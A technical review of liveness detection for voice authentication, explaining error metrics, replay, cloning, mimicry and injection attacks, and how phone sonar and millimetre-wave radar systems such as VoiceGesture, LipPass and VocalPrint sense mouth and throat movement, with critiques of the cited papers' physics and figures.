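# Checking for a live speaker in voice authentication with radar, sonar and motion sensors

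## Why voice systems look for a living speaker

Voice authentication, also called speaker verification, uses a person's speech to decide whether they are who they claim to be. Banks use it to check callers, and phones and smart speakers use it to tell an owner from a guest. It is vulnerable because a microphone records only pressure changes in the air, not what caused them. A recording of the owner, or a copy of their voice from a speech generator, can produce nearly the same signal as their live speech. Liveness detection checks whether the speech comes from a person speaking now. Some liveness checks analyse the sound more closely. Others add a second measurement, such as sound or radio waves reflected from the speaker or vibration measured by a motion sensor, and accept the speech only if a living body appears to be producing it.

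### From enrolment to a yes or no

A user first enrols by speaking a few samples. Software turns each sample into an embedding, a list of perhaps a couple of hundred numbers, arranged so that recordings of one person land close together and recordings of different people land further apart. The system stores the result as a template. When someone later claims to be that user, the software makes an embedding of the new speech and compares it with the template, usually by cosine similarity:

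similarity = (e · t) / (|e| |t|)

Here e is the new embedding and t is the template. The score is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold the operator chose in advance. Nobody speaks the same way twice, so genuine scores stay well short of 1 and any threshold is a compromise. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two recordings of the same speaker.

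Some systems enrol a fixed passphrase and accept nothing else, while others work on free speech. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Continuous Liveness Detection for Voice Authentication on Smart Devices* that a passphrase gives high accuracy from a short utterance but verifies the speaker only once, at login. Free-speech authentication can keep checking throughout a conversation, which suits a voice assistant or a phone call. An impostor needs a recording of the exact phrase to fool a passphrase system, but any clear recording of the user might fool a free-speech system. Some providers prompt the caller for a fresh response each time. This defeats stored recordings but takes the user more effort, and text-to-speech software can still produce the requested words.

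### Counting the errors

The false acceptance rate is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it refuses. Moving the threshold lowers one and raises the other. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 genuine attempts and 200 attacks through the same system at three settings:

| Threshold | Genuine attempts refused | False rejection rate | Attacks accepted | False acceptance rate |
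|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 10 | 1% | 16 | 8% |
| Middle | 40 | 4% | 8 | 4% |
| Strict | 120 | 12% | 1 | 0.5% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, which here is 4%. It boils a system down to one number, and most papers on liveness detection report it. It is not the error rate that users would meet, because an operator can choose another threshold. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, the overview of the latest in a series of public contests for detecting faked speech, raise two objections to it. A working system must fix its threshold before it sees the attacks, and the two errors rarely cost the same. They rank stand-alone detectors by a weighted cost instead:

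cost = β × (false rejection rate) + (false acceptance rate)

The weight β combines how serious each kind of error is with the share of attacks that the organisers expect. The contest sets it at about 1.90, so turning away a genuine speaker counts nearly twice as much as letting in a fake. With this weight, the lax setting in the table has the best (lowest) score at 0.099, compared with 0.116 for the middle setting and 0.233 for the strict one. A bank guarding large transfers would presumably give more weight to letting in a fake.

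ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing defences against faked biometric samples, defines the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) as the share of attacks that pass as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the check classifies as attacks. Testers compute APCER separately for each type of attack instrument, because a large number of easily detected attacks could otherwise keep the overall rate low even if one type always worked.

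### Four routes for an impostor

In a replay attack, an impostor plays the system a recording of the genuine user through a loudspeaker. This takes no special skill or equipment, and social media has plenty of recordings. *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*, by Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues, described replay as arguably the greatest threat, though speech generators were much weaker then.

Synthetic speech is speech that software generates from text, or converts from another person's voice, to sound like the genuine user. An impostor who uses it doesn't need the user to have said the right words. Wang and colleagues describe cloning systems that need only a few seconds of the victim's speech. If the synthetic speech reaches the microphone through a loudspeaker, a check that recognises loudspeakers should catch it, just as it should catch a replayed recording.

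In a mimicry attack, a live person in front of the sensors copies the genuine user's mouth movements while speaking or while a loudspeaker plays other speech. Zhang and colleagues allow the mimic to study a video of the user and practise beforehand. Doing an impression of the user's voice is a different attack, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MagLive*, regard as no real threat because good verification software already resists it.

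An injection attack feeds audio directly into the software, bypassing the microphone. Because no loudspeaker plays in the room, a check for traces of one cannot detect the attack. The ISO standard does not cover injection attacks, since it concerns samples presented to a sensor.

### Why listening alone falls short

Speaker verification software is built to tell people apart, so it accepts a good copy of the right person's voice. Zhang and colleagues cite figures from the 2017 ASVspoof tests, in which replayed recordings raised a verification system's equal error rate from 1.76% to 30.71%. Hong and colleagues later ran a comparable test with cloned voices. They set a verifier's threshold so that it would wrongly accept only 0.01% of attempts by strangers, then cloned 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, using 20 minutes of speech from each person. The verifier accepted between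 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. It was a research model, so these percentages do not carry over directly to deployed services.

The usual remedy is a second program that checks the same audio for signs of synthesis. These detectors can be very accurate. *ASVspoof 5* tested them on 16 attacks absent from the training data, using speech that hundreds of people recorded on their own equipment. The best entry allowed to use outside data reached an EER of 2.59%, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detector developer's paper. AASIST, a well-known older detector used as a baseline, had an EER of 29.12%. The strongest model in *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for comparing detectors, had an EER of 1.20% on recordings of public figures collected from the internet.

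The trouble is that a low figure on one collection does not predict the figure on the next:

- A detector named MoLEx scored 0.03% and 0.18% on two English test sets and 31.94% on a Mandarin one, in the comparison that *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) gives.
- Hong and colleagues' detector had an EER of 0.83% on the cloning systems it had trained on. On 326 clips that drew on eight unfamiliar generators, the rate was 24.84%.
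- In *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of voice cloning, AASIST's EER ran from 0% to 57% across eleven cloning models. At 57% the detector did worse than a coin toss.

Three of the cloning systems in *RVCBench* appear in two versions, and each time AASIST did much better against what looks like the later one, so newer generators don't seem to be consistently harder to detect. Detection seems to depend on whether a generator leaves the kind of trace that the detector happened to learn. Some other weaknesses can be reduced with ordinary engineering. Background noise raised the error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, and training on noisy examples brought it back down to 2.55%. But attackers choose the generator, and there is no equivalent fix for one that nobody has sampled yet.

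Replay is a separate problem because a recording of the genuine user is real speech, with no trace of synthesis. A detector can look only for what the recorder, the loudspeaker and the room added, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a high-quality recording made in quiet surroundings adds very little.

Human listeners also struggle to tell cloned voices from real ones. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), about 300 people judged pairs of clips and another 300 judged single clips. Listeners thought a clone and its real counterpart were the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single voice was real, they correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found an even smaller difference.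 Listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, and 70% and 72% in a repeat experiment. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from the clips, which may have removed some useful clues. Synthetic voices that did not copy a particular person were easier to spot, and listeners labelled only about 40% of them as human.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, used human and artificial voices in scam-call scripts, and listeners' accuracy at telling them apart fell to 37.5%, below chance. The study had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, with two artificial voices and two human ones, so a single odd-sounding actor could shift that figure considerably. The larger studies support the more modest conclusion that an attentive person cannot be relied on to notice an artificial voice on the phone.

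### What a body does that a loudspeaker does not

Speech begins with air from the lungs. In voiced sounds, the air makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate, typically between a hundred and a few hundred times a second, which produces a buzz. The throat and mouth shape the buzz into recognisable sounds through the movement of the articulators, chiefly the lips, jaw and tongue. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) classifies vowels mainly by where the tongue sits, how high it is and whether the lips are rounded, and consonants by where the mouth narrows or closes, how it does so and whether the vocal folds vibrate.

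Speaking visibly moves the lips and jaw, and the vibration of the vocal folds travels through tissue to the skin of the throat and face. These two kinds of movement carry different information. The sounds [p] and [b] both need the lips to close, but only [b] is voiced. A sensor aimed at the mouth would record much the same movement for both, while one measuring the throat would record more vibration during [b]. The vocal folds are still during an [s], so a throat sensor has little to measure, although a microphone picks up a strong hiss.

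A loudspeaker produces the same pressure waves by much simpler means. Current turns a coil attached to a diaphragm into an electromagnet, and a permanent magnet beside it drives the diaphragm back and forth along one line. But to make a [p], a person moves both lips and changes the angle of the jaw. Zhang and colleagues add that articulators often move silently, as when the mouth gets into position for the next word, whereas a moving diaphragm always makes sound.

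Sonar checks, radar checks and body-worn motion sensors all rely on this contrast between a living body and a loudspeaker. They do not depend on which generator made a voice or how faithful the copy is, because even a perfect copy is played through a loudspeaker diaphragm. They therefore do not have to keep pace with improvements in voice generators. However, the contrast does not distinguish the real user from an impostor who is speaking live.

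### Three questions that are easy to run together

"Is this really the user?" bundles three questions. Is someone speaking? Who is it? Are these their words?

Liveness detection checks only whether a live person is speaking, so an impostor can pass it. *AuthGlass* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of voice authentication on smart glasses, describes a system that checks speech for liveness and then compares it with the stored template. A thief who puts on stolen glasses and talks to them should pass the liveness check but fail the comparison. The liveness check should also reject a replayed recording of the owner, which might well pass the comparison.

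Speaker verification checks who is speaking, and voice cloning has made that harder to define. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) collected nearly 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on whether two clips came from the same speaker. Listeners said yes for 59% of clones paired with their source, but for only 69% of pairs of real recordings of one person. Barrington and colleagues reported higher figures for both, and their typical listener matched real pairs almost without error. Differences in the recordings and cloning software could explain the gap. In both studies, listeners matched clones to their source at a rate fairly close to the rate for real recordings of one person, so resemblance is weak evidence of identity when software can produce it.

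The question most easily overlooked is whether the person in front of the device spoke the words the system received. *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who talks into the phone to satisfy a liveness check while the system receives replayed or injected speech in a trusted person's voice. The liveness check correctly detects a speaker and the voice check correctly matches the template, so the system accepts the impostor. Preventing this requires evidence that the person in front of the sensor made the particular sounds the software received.

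### Checks that send out no signal

Several liveness checks gather physical evidence without emitting a signal. An array of microphones can measure the sound field, which is how the energy of a voice spreads around its source. Xu and colleagues did this with microphones along the frame of a pair of glasses and reported over 96% accuracy with 42 people. Other checks detect the breath that accompanies speech, but Zhang and colleagues object that the user must hold the device close. *MagLive* uses a phone's compass sensor to detect the changing magnetic field of a loudspeaker's coil. In tests with 20 speakers and eight playback devices, Sun and colleagues measured an EER of 0.77%. The field fades quickly with distance, so they require the source of the voice to be within 6 cm of the phone. When one phone played recordings at a fifth of its full volume, the check accepted 6.4% of them. A magnetic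 check also detects only the loudspeaker, so it gathers no evidence about what anyone's mouth was doing. Active sensing, such as sonar or radar, tracks the mouth's movement by sending out a signal and measuring its reflection. It can work at a greater distance, up to a metre in Zhang and colleagues' sonar system, and it produces a moment-by-moment record of movement to compare with the recorded words. However, the device has to transmit whenever it checks, and Sun and colleagues warn that high-frequency sound may bother some users.

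## Reading mouth movements with a phone's own sonar

A phone already contains the parts of a simple sonar. Its loudspeaker can play a tone too high for most adults to hear, and its microphone can pick up the echo from the user's face. A still face returns the tone at its original frequency. When the lips, jaw or tongue move, the frequency of the echo shifts slightly, so software can follow the mouth while the person speaks. *Hearing Your Voice is Not Enough* (Zhang, Tan and Yang, 2017) introduced VoiceGesture, a liveness check based on this principle. Zhang and colleagues extended it in 2021 from fixed passphrases to free speech.

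### From a 20 kHz tone to a decision

When a user starts to log in, the loudspeaker at the bottom of the phone plays a steady 20 kHz tone. The microphone simultaneously records the user's voice, the tone arriving directly from the loudspeaker and the tone's reflections from the face. The voice is easy to separate because the frequencies that matter for recognising a speaker lie below 10 kHz. Ordinary speaker verification software uses those frequencies, and the liveness check uses the band around 20 kHz.

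Speech recognition software identifies the words in the voice recording, and a second program lines them up with the audio to find where each phoneme (the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes words) begins and ends. VoiceGesture then cuts the high band at the same moments. For a fixed passphrase, it removes the pauses, stretches or shrinks each piece to its length in the enrolled profile, and joins the pieces, so that speaking a little faster than usual affects the match less. A filter keeps only the band from 19.8 to 20.2 kHz, where the researchers expect the mouth's echoes.

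What remains is a spectrogram, a map of how much energy arrived at each frequency from moment to moment. VoiceGesture summarises it in two ways:

- It sorts the echoes by strength into three levels, and separates movement towards the microphone from movement away from it. For each of the six groups it finds the average frequency during each phoneme, which indicates how fast that part of the face was moving. Zhang and colleagues expect the strongest echoes to come from the lips, the next from the jaw and the weakest from the tongue.
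- It sorts the echoes by frequency into five bands, from 200 Hz below the tone to 200 Hz above it, and finds the average energy in each. This indicates how much of the face was moving at each speed.

This produces eleven contours, each running the length of the passphrase. Echo strength is only loosely linked to particular articulators. Zhang and colleagues note that the lower face moves slowly but reflects a lot of sound because it is large. The system can tolerate wrong articulator labels because it compares a user's contours with the same user's earlier ones.

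Wavelet denoising then cleans each contour. It splits the contour into a slow trend and fine detail, splits the trend again, and does this three times in all. Small values in the detail are probably noise, so the software removes them and puts the contour back together. Finally it compares each new contour, A, with the enrolled one, B, which averages three repetitions of the passphrase:

r = Σ(Aᵢ − Ā)(Bᵢ − B̄) / ((n − 1) s_A s_B)

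Here n is the number of points in the contour, Ā and B̄ are the means, and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations. The correlation r is 1 when the two contours rise and fall together and near 0 when they are unrelated. VoiceGesture averages r over the contours and accepts the speaker as live if the average exceeds a threshold. The check took about half a second on a laptop.

VoiceGesture is stricter than a pure liveness check because it compares the speaker's mouth movements with the owner's profile. To pass, a stranger speaking live into the phone would have to move their mouth like the owner. When 12 of the participants spoke the same passphrase in their own ways, the system told them apart with close to 100% accuracy.

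### How finely a phone can measure movement

An echo from a moving lip picks up a Doppler shift twice. A lip moving towards the phone meets the crests of the tone more often than a still lip would, and it then sends them back while it is still approaching. Each step raises the frequency by about the same fraction, the lip's speed divided by the speed of sound. If the loudspeaker and microphone sit side by side, the total shift is

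Δf ≈ 2 f₀ v cos α / c

where f₀ is the frequency of the tone, v is the lip's speed, α is the angle between its path and the line to the phone, and c is the speed of sound, about 343 m/s. A lip moving straight towards the phone at 0.1 m/s therefore shifts a 20 kHz tone by 2 × 20,000 × 0.1 / 343, or about 11.7 Hz. If it moves at 60 degrees to that line, the shift is half as large. Movement away from the phone lowers the frequency instead.

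Zhang, Tan and Yang leave out the factor of 2. They treat the lip as a transmitter and count only the shift on the sound's way back to the phone, which gives 5.8 Hz for the same movement. The phone can detect slower movements than they calculate, because a 1 Hz shift in an echo means about half the 0.017 m/s they give.

Their other, more serious mistake is to say that VoiceGesture can resolve frequencies 1 Hz apart because the phone takes 192,000 samples a second. Frequency resolution depends on the length of the recording being analysed, and faster sampling only raises the highest frequency that can be measured. Two tones 1 Hz apart take a full second to drift one cycle out of step. In the 250 ms window that VoiceGesture uses, they drift by a quarter of a cycle and look much like a single tone. A 250 ms window can separate frequencies only if they are at least about 4 Hz apart (1 divided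 by 0.25 seconds), which in an echo corresponds to a speed difference of 0.034 m/s. The tests fit this explanation, since recording at 48 kHz instead of 192 kHz raised the EER only from about 1.2% to 2.01%.

Zhang and colleagues give 250 ms as the length of a phoneme, which is too long for the passphrases they describe. They count 10 to 20 phonemes in a passphrase of two to four words and expect it to take one or two seconds, so each phoneme lasts closer to 100 ms. A 250 ms window therefore mixes each sound with its neighbours, while a window short enough to isolate one sound could not distinguish frequencies less than about 10 Hz apart.

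All this weakens their explanation of how VoiceGesture tells people apart. They cite measurements of five speakers making the same sound, whose lip speeds differed by 0.04 m/s on average and whose jaw speeds differed by 0.06 m/s. In an echo, those become frequency differences of about 4.7 Hz and 7 Hz, which is only one or two steps on a 4 Hz scale, though they describe the margin as wide. Software can locate the centre of a single clean peak more finely than 4 Hz, but a face returns many overlapping echoes.

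The correlation step also discards most of a steady difference in speed. If one person made every movement 30% faster than another but in the same pattern, their frequency contours would still correlate perfectly. So the method probably distinguishes speakers in the tests by their pattern of movement across a phrase, such as which sounds bring a large movement and when the echo strengthens. The speed figures are therefore poor grounds for expecting the same success with other people or phrases, though this doesn't make the measured error rates wrong.

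### What 21 speakers and 1,600 attacks showed

The 21 participants were students aged 21 to 35, 11 men and 10 women, some of them non-native English speakers. Each chose ten passphrases and tried each one ten times, for 2,100 genuine attempts. The tests took place in classrooms, apartments and offices, with ventilation noise and people chatting. For the 1,000 replay attacks, the researchers played recordings of ten participants through a desktop loudspeaker, a phone and a pair of earbuds. For the 600 mimicry attacks, four people each imitated six participants, using videos that showed only the lower half of the face.

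| Test of VoiceGesture | Accuracy | EER |
|---|---|---|
| Replay attacks | 99.3% | 1.26% |
| Mimicry attacks | 99.3% | 1.21% |
| Free speech | 97.65% | 3.52% |
| Phone at the ear | 98.61% | 2.24% |
| Phone 1 cm from its enrolled position | 99.25% | 1.89% |
| Phone 2 cm from its enrolled position | 96.91% | 5.99% |
| Phone 3 cm from its enrolled position | 94.05% | 7.38% |
| Enrolment on one model, login on another | 96.58% to 96.98% | not given |

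An EER of 1.26% means that roughly 13 of the 1,000 replays were accepted and 26 of the 2,100 genuine attempts were rejected. For mimicry, about 7 of the 600 attacks would have passed. Surprisingly, the mimics did no better than the loudspeakers, even though they gave the sonar a moving mouth to detect. Four amateurs with a video may be a weak test. A video also shows little of the tongue, so even a careful mimic has to guess part of the movement.

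Sorting the echoes by strength worked better overall, but sorting them by frequency worked better against mimics. Sorting by frequency alone still had an EER of 4.67%, and only combining the two methods brought the rate near 1%. Participants who moved their mouths less had higher false acceptance rates, so the check presumably gives less protection to people who mumble.

For free speech, users enrol by reading a passage that contains every English phoneme. The software stores a template for each one and gives more weight to those the user pronounces consistently. Short, simple sounds tended to be more consistent than diphthongs such as the vowel in "day". Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of about two percentage points in accuracy acceptable in return for protecting a whole conversation. The long window may explain part of the loss, because it blends neighbouring sounds together. This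 does little harm in a fixed passphrase, where each sound always has the same neighbours, but in free speech the neighbours change.

Changing phones also raised the share of wrong decisions, from under 1% to just over 3%, when participants enrolled on one of three Samsung models and logged in on the other two. The models had different audio chips and differed in length by up to 1.4 cm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system can still accommodate different phones. That seems fair for these three, but all were large phones from the mid-2010s, and other makes may differ more.

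### How the phone is held

VoiceGesture works with the phone at the ear or in front of the mouth, which its developers present as an advantage over earlier checks. The displacement tests in the table show that this freedom is limited. Moving the phone 3 cm from its enrolled position raised the EER to 7.38%. Shifts up or down reduced accuracy the most, because they change the microphone's relative distances to the articulators.

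Zhang and colleagues reply that in practice the phone stays within about 1 cm, since people bring the microphone close to the mouth and a passphrase lasts only a second or two. This answers the worry about a shaking hand better than the worry about habit, because someone who enrols at a desk and logs in weeks later while walking may well hold the phone 2 cm from where it was. The developers accept that the phone must be near the mouth, so it can't be lying on a table. The 2021 version needed an array of microphones to work at up to a metre. The developers also expect a beard or a change in the mouth to alter the echoes over time, and suggest updating the profile periodically.

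Some of the same researchers had already encountered the problem with VoiceLive (2016), which uses the microphones at the top and bottom of the phone to work out where each sound comes from. A sound made lower in the mouth reaches the bottom microphone slightly earlier. At 192,000 samples a second, a delay of one sample corresponds to 1.77 mm of extra distance, so the phone can register small differences. In a preliminary experiment for *A Continuous Liveness Detection System for Text-independent Speaker Verification* (2021), Zhang, Tan and colleagues placed six microphones in front of two people as they spoke. The phonemes seemed to come from points across an area of about 4 cm by 4 cm in the mouth and nose, and the source of the vowels roughly followed the position of the tongue.

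Two microphones give only one delay for each phoneme, which is not enough to locate its source, so VoiceLive compares the sequence of delays across a passphrase with the user's enrolled sequence. A stationary loudspeaker produces every phoneme in the same place, so the delay hardly changes. The testers also moved loudspeakers around the phone during playback, which changed the delays but did not reproduce the enrolled sequence. With 12 participants, VoiceLive had an EER of 1.05% against replay for fixed passphrases and 2.61% for free speech.

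VoiceLive also did well against injection attacks, for which the researchers recorded the user in stereo on a second phone. With that phone 30 cm from the mouth, the EER was 0.43%, and by 150 cm it was zero. The delays in a recording made from a distance vary too little to match those from a phone held at the lips.

For the same reason, VoiceLive originally needed the genuine user to hold the phone close to the mouth and in the enrolled position. The 2021 version adds sonar to relax this requirement. The gyroscope measures how far the phone has tilted. The loudspeaker emits 50 ms beeps between 18 and 23 kHz, and the time the echo takes to return from the face gives the distance. The software then recalculates the enrolled delays for the new position. With the phone 5 to 15 cm further away and tilted by 30 to 60 degrees, accuracy was around 50% without this correction and 99.05% with it. This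 recovery is surprisingly complete, because the differences between phonemes shrink with distance. The researchers estimate that at 30 cm they are less than 1 cm, or five or six samples, so they must already be much smaller at 15 cm than at the lips. The measured distances were also 0.6 to 0.9 cm too short on average. An independent repeat of this test would be valuable.

### Interference, children and animals

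Ordinary noise interferes less with sonar than with a microphone check, because voices and ventilation produce little sound near 20 kHz. But Shang, Chen and Wu object in *SRVoice* (2018) that VoiceGesture cannot work if an attacker plays high-frequency sound to disrupt it. The most direct effect would presumably be to lock out the genuine user, because noise in the sonar's band makes the echoes less like the enrolled profile. If the device then relied on the voice alone, the user would lose the protection of the liveness check.

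Shang and colleagues avoid the problem by using only the frequencies of ordinary speech. The user rests the bottom of the phone on the throat, where one microphone picks up mainly the vibration of the vocal folds. The other microphone records sound from the mouth, about 10 cm away. The relation between the two recordings differs from person to person, and a loudspeaker does not reproduce it. With a six-digit passphrase, the system accepted 99.04% of genuine attempts and rejected every attack. In their 2021 extension of VoiceGesture, Zhang and colleagues criticise this design for making people hold a phone to the throat, but they do not address the point about interference.

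They also describe the 20 kHz tone as inaudible, which is true for most adults. But high-frequency hearing fades with age, and some children and teenagers can hear a tone close to 20 kHz if it is loud enough. Many more can hear 18 kHz, where VoiceLive's beeps begin. Dogs and cats hear well above both frequencies. The youngest participants were 21 in the VoiceGesture tests and 25 in the VoiceLive tests, so neither set of tests shows how children would react. A tone that lasts only as long as a passphrase may not bother anyone much, but playing one throughout a conversation is harder to justify.

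### LipPass and later systems

The LipPass system (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2018) also plays a 20 kHz tone, but it identifies the user from mouth movements alone, so background speech should not interfere. *Lip Reading-Based User Authentication Through Acoustic Sensing on Smartphones* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes the full system and its tests with 48 people.

LipPass first subtracts each short spectrum from the next. The tone travelling directly from loudspeaker to microphone and the echoes from furniture hardly vary, so subtraction removes most of both and leaves the echoes from whatever is moving. LipPass then uses a neural network that learns to compress the echo pattern and rebuild it, so that the compressed version keeps the most important details, whereas VoiceGesture relies on features its designers chose by hand. Finally, LipPass classifies each word separately and takes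 a vote, giving more weight to words with more phonemes.

The two teams disagree about which frequency shifts come from the mouth. Lu and colleagues put the mouth's echoes within 40 Hz of the tone and attribute shifts of 50 to 200 Hz to larger body movements such as walking or stretching out a hand. VoiceGesture treats all shifts up to 200 Hz as potentially useful. The narrower band is more physically plausible. A 200 Hz shift implies a speed of 1.7 m/s, whereas the average lip and jaw speeds that Zhang, Tan and Yang plot for five speakers are all below 0.16 m/s, which would shift the tone by less than 20 Hz. The lips and jaw sometimes move faster than these averages during speech, but VoiceGesture's outer bands may well be picking up the user's head and hand too.

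LipPass also supports the idea that people differ mainly in the pattern of their movements. Its analysis window lasts only 46 ms, so it can only distinguish frequencies about 22 Hz or more apart, a resolution five times coarser than VoiceGesture's. The entire frequency range that Lu and colleagues assign to the mouth is only about four times that wide. Even so, LipPass identified registered users correctly 90.2% of the time, in groups of ten users and two impostors.

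Noise and darkness made little difference to LipPass's accuracy, which was 95.3% in a laboratory, 92.4% in a train station, 94.9% in a dark laboratory and 91.7% in a pub. The accuracy of a commercial voice login that the researchers tested alongside it fell to 34.3% in the station and 21.3% in the pub. Distance mattered more, as LipPass maintained 95% accuracy only when the phone was less than 12 cm from the mouth.

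Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Lu and colleagues say that LipPass detected 93.1% of impostors, which should mean 6.9% got through, but they also give an overall false acceptance rate of 1.2%. They report 89.1% accuracy when the phone sampled sound at 22.05 kHz, but that rate cannot properly capture anything above about 11 kHz, such as a 20 kHz tone.

LipPass adds a way to handle users who log in while eating, drinking, shaving or putting on face cream, which VoiceGesture ignores. These activities change the echoes so much that accuracy fell to 51.4% when LipPass made no allowance for them. LipPass therefore recognises what the user is doing and compares the speech with samples recorded during the same activity, so users have to enrol separately for each activity they want to cover. LipPass also has trouble with phrases that sound alike. It accepted genuine users more than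 90% of the time when they said a similar phrase instead of the enrolled one, because words such as "bed" and "bad" need nearly the same mouth movements.

Lu and colleagues tested deliberate attacks on three registered users, with three attackers for each method. Replayed speech passed less than 6% of the time in every setting. Attackers who copied the user's mouth movements from a video passed almost 15% of the time in the laboratory and less than 10% elsewhere. The most successful attackers recorded the sonar echoes while the user spoke and played them to the phone later. They passed nearly 20% of the time in the laboratory and less than 12% elsewhere. In 2017, Zhang, Tan and Yang had argued that this attack would fail because echoes recorded from another position would not match the profile. The LipPass result suggests that the difference in position gives only partial protection. Lu and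 colleagues argue that an attacker would have to stay at least 50 cm away to avoid notice, and that echoes recorded at that distance are too weak for the attack to work.

When a phone plays the same tone at every login, echoes recorded at one login can be reused at another. *Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns* (2021) presents FaceLip, which varies the sound each time according to a random challenge, so echoes from an earlier login should no longer match. Its designers call the lip motion pattern unforgeable and consider earlier lip-sensing schemes vulnerable to replay and synthesis. However, FaceLip protects face recognition, so it does not link the moving face to the words a voice system received, a gap that Hao and colleagues identified.

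*EarPass* (2024) uses phone sonar to sense the ear instead of the mouth. It identifies the person answering a call by how sound reflects off their ear, without earphones or changes to the phone. This suits someone who holds the phone in the usual way and may not have spoken yet. But an ear changes little when its owner speaks, so the echo cannot show where a voice on the line came from.

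## Measuring throat vibration with radar

Phone sonar tracks the lips and jaw, but the voice begins in the larynx. Radar can measure the vibration that reaches the skin of the neck without touching the speaker. Most of the systems described here use millimetre-wave radar at about 77 GHz, a frequency that cars also use to detect obstacles. Its waves are about 3.9 mm long, compared with 17 mm for a 20 kHz tone in air. Background noise hardly affects them because they are radio waves, not sound.

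### From a chirp to a movement of the skin

A frequency-modulated radar transmits chirps, short bursts of radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. An echo takes time to return, and by then the radar is transmitting at a slightly higher frequency. A circuit called a mixer combines the echo with the outgoing chirp and produces a signal at the difference between their frequencies. A more distant object returns a later echo, so the difference is larger:

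f_m = 2SR / c

Here f_m is the frequency of the mixed signal, S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises, R is the distance to the object and c is the speed of light. *VocalPrint* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020) used a radar whose frequency rises by 71.5 MHz every microsecond. An echo from a throat 20 cm away returns after 1.3 billionths of a second, which gives a mixed signal of about 95 kHz.

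A Fourier transform splits the mixed signal into its component frequencies, each of which corresponds to a distance. This produces a range profile, which gives the echo strength in each distance bin. Each bin is c / 2B wide, where B is the chirp's frequency span. VocalPrint's 4 GHz span gives bins of 3.75 cm, which are narrow enough to separate a speaker from the wall behind but much too wide to resolve vibration. If the skin moves by 10 µm, the frequency of the mixed signal changes by only about 5 Hz, and a single chirp cannot separate frequencies less than about 18 kHz apart.

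The phase of the mixed signal, meaning its position within its cycle, is far more sensitive. When the skin moves by a distance d, the wave's round trip changes by 2d, and each extra wavelength adds a full turn (2π radians) to the phase. The movement is therefore

d = cΔψ / (4πf)

where Δψ is the change in phase and f is the radar's frequency. At 77 GHz, a movement of 10 µm, about a seventh of the width of a human hair, shifts the phase by

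Δψ = 4π × (77 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10⁻⁶) / (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 0.03 radians

or just under two degrees. The same movement would shift the phase of a 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal by only 0.001 radians, so Wi-Fi sensing is better suited to larger movements.

Each chirp measures the skin's position once. VocalPrint transmits about 15,000 chirps a second, which is more than enough for vocal folds that vibrate a few hundred times a second. The phase repeats each time the skin moves half a wavelength, or 1.9 mm, so software has to count whole cycles when the speaker sways.

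Researchers disagree about how far the skin moves. Li and colleagues mention vocal vibrations of 2 to 3 mm. *mmSafe* (Hao, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.3 to 1.5 mm, which seems to describe the vocal folds and not the skin above them. *RadioMic* (Ozturk, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that sound causes vibrations on the order of micrometres. The smallest figure is the most plausible for skin, because the tissue between the vocal folds and the skin absorbs much of the movement. Li and colleagues also say their radar resolves displacements of about 1 mm. By their formula, 1 mm would shift the phase by half a cycle, so the radar should resolve much smaller displacements.

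### Isolating one throat from a roomful of echoes

Recognising a speaker requires detail in the signal that recovering words does not. Li and colleagues first tried an existing radar speech recognition method on two people saying the same sentence. Ordinary speech recognition software could process the output, but the two speakers' spectra were nearly identical over stretches of 10 ms. The method had lost the detail that distinguishes voices, so Li and colleagues designed VocalPrint's processing to preserve it.

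The first stage compensates for body movement. If the speaker leans by more than half a bin (about 1.9 cm), the throat's echo moves into the next bin and the software reads the phase of something other than the throat. To correct for this, VocalPrint shifts each new range profile to best match the average of the earlier ones. It scores each shift by multiplying the two profiles bin by bin and adding up the products. It first finds the whole-bin shift with the highest score, then searches nearby for a more exact one.

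The second stage removes clutter, the echoes from everything other than the throat. VocalPrint treats three sources differently:

- Furniture and other background objects return many weak, random echoes. VocalPrint maps the echoes by distance and speed, compares each cell of the map with its surroundings, and keeps only the cells that stand out. With the chosen threshold, a cell of background clutter has about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving.
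- People walking past return strong echoes but do not stay at one distance. VocalPrint compares 16 successive maps and deletes any cell that is empty in one of them.
- The chin, collar and chest may lie in the same distance bin as the throat, where they add a constant to its signal. On a plot with phase as the angle and strength as the distance from the origin, the vibrating skin traces part of a circle, and the constant moves the circle's centre. VocalPrint fits a circle to the measurements and subtracts its centre.

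Li and colleagues say the second of these steps removes anything moving at 0.11 m/s or more. But if each map covers one 9 ms frame, an object at that speed travels only 1.6 cm during the comparison, less than half a bin. The real minimum speed is probably nearer 0.26 m/s, which is still slower than walking.

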